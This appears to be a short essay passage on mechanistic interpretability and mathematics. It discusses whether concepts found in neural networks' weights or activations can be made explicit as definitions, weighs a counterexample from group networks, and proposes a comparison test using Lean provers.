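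Asvin G. distinguishes implicit concepts from explicit ones. An implicit concept helps only the solver that has it, but once someone makes it explicit, other people can criticise it, teach it and use it in proofs. Schut and colleagues did part of this by passing on concepts through examples, but they did not produce definitions. Examples alone would not be enough in mathematics, because a proof has to rely on a definition or lemma.

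The group networks are a modest counterexample to Hadari and Koberda's claim. Wu and colleagues found ρ-sets by studying the weights, and this led to their theorem about when the right answer gets the highest score. But they also needed representation theory and a proof of their own, and the networks were doing calculations that mathematicians could already do. Hadari and Koberda seem right that inspection alone is not enough, but it can suggest mathematics for people to work out.

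A stronger counterexample would be a concept found in a prover's activations that helps prove theorems existing methods cannot. Researchers could write the concept as a Lean definition with its basic lemmas, give these to a second prover that lacks it, and see whether that prover proves more theorems. They should also test the second prover with definitions and lemmas taken from the first prover's written proofs instead. If those help just as much, examining the activations added nothing. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.
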